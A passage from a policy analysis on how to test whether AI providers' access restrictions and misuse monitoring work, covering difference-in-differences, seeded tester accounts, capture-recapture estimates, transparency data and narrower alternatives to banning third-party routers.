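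Payment may be a smaller problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors whatever they find, and some decline the money. The American and British government institutes and METR, an independent evaluator, have no financial ties to OpenAI beyond free use of its models, but they still depend on the company for access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

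Approved programmes are therefore a good way to handle the riskiest access, but a poor replacement for letting outsiders test models already on sale. Far more people can do this testing, and they can start as soon as a model comes out and publish without the company's permission. A legal safe harbour and a working appeals process would protect much of this research without giving anyone access to weights or unreleased models.

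The law may eventually give companies less discretion over deeper access. The EU code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders assess their models for the most serious risks, and to give those outsiders adequate access and time. It makes exceptions if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators. In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted report. The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so the audit would cover misuse monitoring only as far as the framework does.

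## How to test a restriction, and what narrower measures could do

A provider that bans more accounts after restricting a route has not necessarily become better at catching misusers. If M is the number of misusing accounts, r is recall and F is the number of innocent accounts banned by mistake, then

bans = r × M + F

Suppose a provider bans 500 accounts in one quarter and 800 in the next. A change in any of the three quantities could explain the rise:

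| | Misusing accounts | Recall | Mistaken bans | Total bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1,000 | 40% | 100 | 500 |
| Second quarter, if misuse grew | 1,750 | 40% | 100 | 800 |
| Second quarter, if recall rose | 1,000 | 70% | 100 | 800 |
| Second quarter, if mistakes rose | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 800 |

Reports to the police are just as hard to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the referral count. An earlier figure would help only a little, because a rise from, say, 150 to 200 could still have any of the causes in the table. Testing whether a restriction worked requires an estimate of how much misuse the provider missed.

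### Comparing routes before and after a rule

OpenAI's approval rule is a good candidate for a test because it took effect on a known date, 20 November 2026, and covers routers and gateways but not ordinary apps built on the API. Researchers could measure the change in recall on routers and subtract the change on apps over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences.

To measure recall, the share of harmful requests that monitoring flags, reviewers need data other than bans. They could take a random sample of stored requests from each route, judge them by one written standard without knowing the route or date, and check how many of the harmful ones the live monitoring had flagged. Because misuse is rare, a simple random sample would have to be huge. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten harmful ones. Reviewers can use a smaller sample by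 selecting suspicious-looking requests more often and adjusting the results to account for this.

Suppose recall on routers rises from 30% to 50% after the rule, and recall on apps rises from 40% to 48%. The estimated effect of the rule is

(50 − 30) − (48 − 40) = 12 percentage points

The 8 points on apps presumably come from something that affected both routes, such as a better classifier.

This estimate is right only if recall on the two routes would have risen equally without the rule. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether recall on the two routes moved together in the months before. They should also leave out the period from 21 October to 19 November, because some routers probably began checking their customers as soon as OpenAI announced the rule.

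Other changes made on the same day are harder to account for. OpenAI tightened its distillation wording in the same revision, which probably affects routers more than apps. Some large resellers have contracts that already permit what they do, so researchers should analyse them separately. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not solve the problem because, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic's ownership rule took effect on 12 November, only eight days before OpenAI's.

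Displacement does the most damage, because the method assumes that the rule leaves the comparison route alone. Suppose routers and apps each have 1,000 misusing accounts, and the rule drives 300 of them from routers to apps. Routers now have 700 and apps have 1,300. The comparison gives

(700 − 1,000) − (1,300 − 1,000) = −600

so the rule appears to have eliminated 600 misusing accounts, although there are still 2,000. If the 300 had moved to another company's model, the comparison would show a fall of 300. That would be correct for OpenAI but not for the public.

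Recall on routers can also rise simply because undetected misusers have left. Researchers can partly correct for both problems by adding up misuse across all of OpenAI's routes. Routers could help track misusers who leave OpenAI altogether, since a router that stops selling GPT can see whether the customers it had flagged switched to Claude or an open-weight model. The study should run for at least six months, because spam took about four months to recover after McColo was disconnected.

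OpenAI could make the comparison much stronger by approving qualified routers in random order. Routers still waiting would be the comparison group, and their characteristics should differ from those of the approved routers only by chance. If OpenAI instead approves the best-run routers first, approval will look more effective than it is. A random order would be awkward if routers had to stop selling GPT while they waited, so OpenAI would need to give them temporary permission.

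### Running seeded accounts

A more direct test is to have authorised people imitate misusers to see whether the provider notices. Researchers have already tested intermediaries in a similar way, using bait such as the email addresses shared with Facebook apps and the cloud credentials planted with AI routers.

Testers would open accounts on each route and follow the same scripts. In one script, an account might do ordinary programming for two weeks and then request a phishing kit, piece by piece, aimed at a fictitious bank. Nobody would publish the output. Other accounts would make similar but legitimate requests, perhaps as a security trainer preparing a course, to measure how often the provider flags innocent people.

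The provider's reviewers must not know which accounts belong to testers. An independent person should keep a list of those accounts and step in if the provider is about to report a tester to the police or suspend a whole router. Testers should also spread their accounts over several routers, because if they all used one shared key, a single ban would count as dozens of detections.

These invented results are for 50 misusing accounts on each route:

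| Route | Detected within 1 day | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | 15 | 26 | 35 | 15 |
| Routers | 12 | 17 | 20 | 30 |

The provider detects 70% of the accounts on its own app and 40% of those on routers. Average detection delays would misleadingly favor routers, because they leave out the harder cases that the provider never detected there. The provider caught most of the detected router accounts within a day, but took longer to catch the typical detected app account. Testers should therefore report the share of accounts detected by each date. They should also record whether the provider acted before the script reached its harmful goal, since Pramod and colleagues found that monitors often flag an attack after it has succeeded.

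With 50 accounts per route, the 95% margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 19 points. With ten per route, it would be about 42 points, too large to tell which route was better. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 accounts per route.

A classifier may flag a harmless script less often than a real attack, which would make the measured detection rates too low on every route. The comparison between routes would still be useful, because every route gets the same scripts. A more serious weakness is that testers can only imitate methods they know about, and the test doesn't show how many real misusers there are or where they go after a restriction.

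The testers would need permission. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", but its policies let it make case-by-case exceptions for chosen partners, sometimes under written terms. The risk to the company is low because the testers only need to send prompts and read answers, the shallowest level of access that Hurel and colleagues describe. Hurel and colleagues also include checking whether safeguards still hold after release in an outside evaluator's work. The British AI Security Institute could run such a test, as could a university that has an agreement with the provider and the routers.

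### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish. If two groups look separately for accounts that misuse a model, the same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many such accounts exist.

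Suppose the provider finds 200 misusing accounts and outsiders find 50, of which 20 are on both lists. The provider found 20 of the outsiders' 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the others, its 200 accounts are 40% of the total:

estimated total = 200 × 50 / 20 = 500

estimated recall = 20 / 50 = 40%

Suppose that in the quarter after a restriction, the provider finds 210, outsiders find 40 and the overlap is 24. The estimated total is 210 × 40 / 24 = 350, and the provider's estimated recall is 24 / 40 = 60%.

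| | Provider found | Outsiders found | On both lists | Estimated total | Estimated recall | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 50 | 20 | 500 | 40% | 300 |
| After | 210 | 40 | 24 | 350 | 60% | 140 |

The overlap suggests that missed misuse fell by more than half, a change the ban figures would barely show because the provider's own count rose by only 5%. But the lists are so short that chance could nearly explain the whole improvement. The 95% range for the 20-point rise in recall runs from about 0 to 40 points.

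The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an account more likely to appear on the other. Sharing tips breaks this assumption. Suppose the outsiders told the provider about eight of the accounts in the second quarter. Without those tips, the provider would have found 202 accounts and the overlap would have been 16. The estimate would then be 202 × 40 / 16 = 505, and recall would be 40%, almost the same as before the restriction. The tips led to eight more bans, which raised true recall only to about 42% (210 / 505), but the inflated overlap makes it look like 60%.

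Companies should keep sharing tips. To stop tips from distorting the statistics, they can record how and when they first learned of each account, and leave out of the overlap any account that the provider found only because of a tip. Alternatively, outsiders could give their list to a third party and send the tips a few days later, after the provider has finalized its own list, though they should pass on urgent threats immediately.

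Estimated recall is also too high if the provider and outsiders both catch careless misusers more easily than careful ones. Suppose there are 100 careless misusers and 400 careful ones. The provider catches 80% of the careless and 20% of the careful, or 160 in all. Outsiders catch 40% and 5%, or 60 in all. If their detections are independent within each type of misuser, about 36 misusers will appear on both lists. The estimated total is then 160 × 60 / 36, or about 267 instead of 500, so the provider's estimated recall is 60% when its true recall is 32%. Separate estimates for careless and careful misusers would solve this, but researchers would need an observable sign of carefulness, such as whether someone splits a task across accounts.

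Finding a suitable second group is difficult because prompts are private. A security firm may have a phishing email and its sender's address, but it usually can't tell which model wrote the text. Even when the provider has banned the sender, people may not realise that the two records concern the same person. Such missed matches make both the overlap and recall look smaller than they are. Routers would be a better source, since they handle the same requests as the provider and could match cases by safety identifier. But they would have to search with their own classifiers, because two companies using the same one would miss the same cases.

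### What a company would have to publish

These tests require figures broken down by access route. Researchers could do much of the analysis with monthly totals, which would not reveal how the provider detects misuse.

| Figure | Why researchers need it | What Anthropic and OpenAI publish |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts and requests on each route | To turn counts into rates | Apparently nothing by route |
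| Bans by route and type of misuse | To separate serious harm from distillation and pricing breaches | Totals for some kinds of misuse, but apparently not by route |
| How and when the company first learned of each case | To remove tips from the overlap | Some case studies |
| Successful appeals on each route | To estimate mistaken bans | Overall totals from Anthropic |
| Time from the first harmful request to the block | To measure delay | Durations in a few case studies |
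| Results of blind reviews and seeded tests | To estimate recall | Apparently nothing by route |
| Dates of changes to classifiers and rules | To avoid crediting the wrong change | Dates of policy changes and some safeguards |
| Intermediaries approved, refused and suspended | To see what the approval rule did | Apparently nothing so far |

Anthropic's transparency hub has published useful half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals, although successful appeals understate the number of mistaken bans because some people never appeal. The company's count of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse in a year is also useful, but it isn't broken down by access route, so it can't show whether closing a route helped.

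OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A Chinese news report, *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (新浪网, 2026), adds that it will come out early in the year and cover the second half of 2026, including violence prevention and how well OpenAI's safeguards work. The approval rule took effect with about six weeks of that period left, so a single total for the half-year would mix data from before and after the rule. Monthly figures by route would let researchers begin the first comparison.

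### Five alternatives to a full ban

Providers can often get the information they want without closing an access route for everyone. The table compares a full ban on third-party access with five narrower measures.

| Measure | What it adds to detection | Who bears the burden | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Ends the use of shared keys and unfamiliar clients on that route | All its users and the companies that serve them | Misusers move to stolen accounts or other models |
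| Approved intermediaries | Customer records and someone to help investigate | Routers, especially small ones, and customers who want anonymity | Illegal resellers don't apply, and approved ones may relax their checks |
| Required safety identifiers | A separate history for each user behind a shared key | Developers, and users who lose some privacy | Developers send useless codes, and banned users open new accounts |
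| Verified access to risky capabilities | A known user and purpose for the most dangerous requests | Security and biology professionals, especially independent ones | Insiders and people with forged or stolen credentials get in |
| Client certification | Honest labels and properly linked requests | Makers of harnesses, especially volunteers | Users modify the program or copy its label |
| Shared threat indicators | Leads from other companies | People whom one company has wrongly listed | Misusers change cards and addresses, or use a company outside the scheme |

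Approving intermediaries is only as useful as the checks behind the approval. A provider could test those checks by running seeded accounts on approved routers. Huxiu notes that OpenAI has promised consistent and proportionate enforcement but has not explained how this will work.

Requiring safety identifiers would probably improve detection with less effort than any of the other measures, and the requirement could also cover the apps that OpenAI's approval rule exempts. OpenAI currently recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them. They don't carry over between its interfaces, so a developer whose app produces both text and images has to send the same identifier to each. If the developer forgets, the user's image requests aren't linked to their text requests.

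A provider could reject requests without a customer identifier, but some developers would then send the same identifier for every customer or a new one for every request. Both patterns are easy to spot in the traffic. Identifiers still work best alongside checks on the intermediary, which could otherwise give a banned customer a new identifier.

#### Verified access for cybersecurity

OpenAI already verifies users of its riskiest cybersecurity models through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The company rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. Applicants must provide extra identification and describe their professional use, and OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to a specialist model.

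According to OpenAI, approval for Daybreak Blue covers only a specific person or service, account and project, and a particular model and product. Daybreak Red, a separate level, requires another approval. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, a customer also has to list the IP addresses it will connect from. That should make a stolen key much less useful, because the thief would have to connect through the customer's network. OpenAI also tells customers not to enable Trusted Access on an account that serves their own customers or other third parties, so a router should not be able to resell that access.

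Verified access could improve monitoring of ordinary accounts too. Suppose a provider flags 1,000 ordinary accounts for suspicious hacking requests, and 50 of those accounts belong to misusers and 600 to security professionals. If all 600 professionals move to verified access, the provider still flags the same 50 misusers, but among 400 accounts instead of 1,000. The share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers rises from 5% to 12.5%. In practice, some professionals would not apply or qualify, so the gain would be smaller.

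Under the programme's terms, OpenAI can make customers pay for third parties' claims if someone uses the customers' approved credentials in breach of the rules, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this are exempt. A large security company can probably insure itself against this liability, but an independent researcher may decide not to apply. Safeguards can also still block approved members' defensive work.

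OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An approved employee who turns to crime would be harder to spot, because requests for exploits are normal in that job. Someone who writes scam messages doesn't need a specialist model and would never apply. Still, verification affects far fewer people than a ban on routers or harnesses, and it targets the capabilities where closed models have the clearest lead over open-weight ones.

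#### Certifying clients and sharing indicators

Client certification would work somewhat like the registration of telephones after *Carterfone*. A harness maker would show that its program identifies itself accurately, links requests from the same session and sends users to the provider's login page. In return, the provider would agree not to block the program without a documented reason. Certification would have dealt with the unfamiliar traffic that set off Anthropic's abuse filters in January 2026, and would give harness makers much less reason to disguise their programs as Claude Code.

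Certification would do little to stop a determined misuser. Anyone can edit an open-source harness after it passes, and whoever runs a program can copy a secret key hidden inside it. A provider could demand proof from the user's hardware that the program is unmodified, but this would exclude people who adapt their tools for good reasons. Certification is therefore better suited to reducing false positives than to catching criminals.

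Companies can share threat indicators, such as stolen card numbers, email addresses and the IP addresses of illegal resellers. This is the only one of these measures that directly helps when misusers move to another company. In the displacement formula, it raises r₂, the share of displaced misuse that somebody detects. Companies already cooperate in this way against child abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* says the need for coordination across organisations is well established and links to Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about offenders.

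Fraud and hacking are harder to handle this way, because companies are more likely to disagree about which accounts are harmful. If one company wrongly lists a security researcher and the others ban listed accounts automatically, the researcher could lose access to every leading model. Companies that receive an indicator should record where it came from, treat it as a reason to investigate, and tell the others when an appeal succeeds. Sharing indicators also can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model privately.
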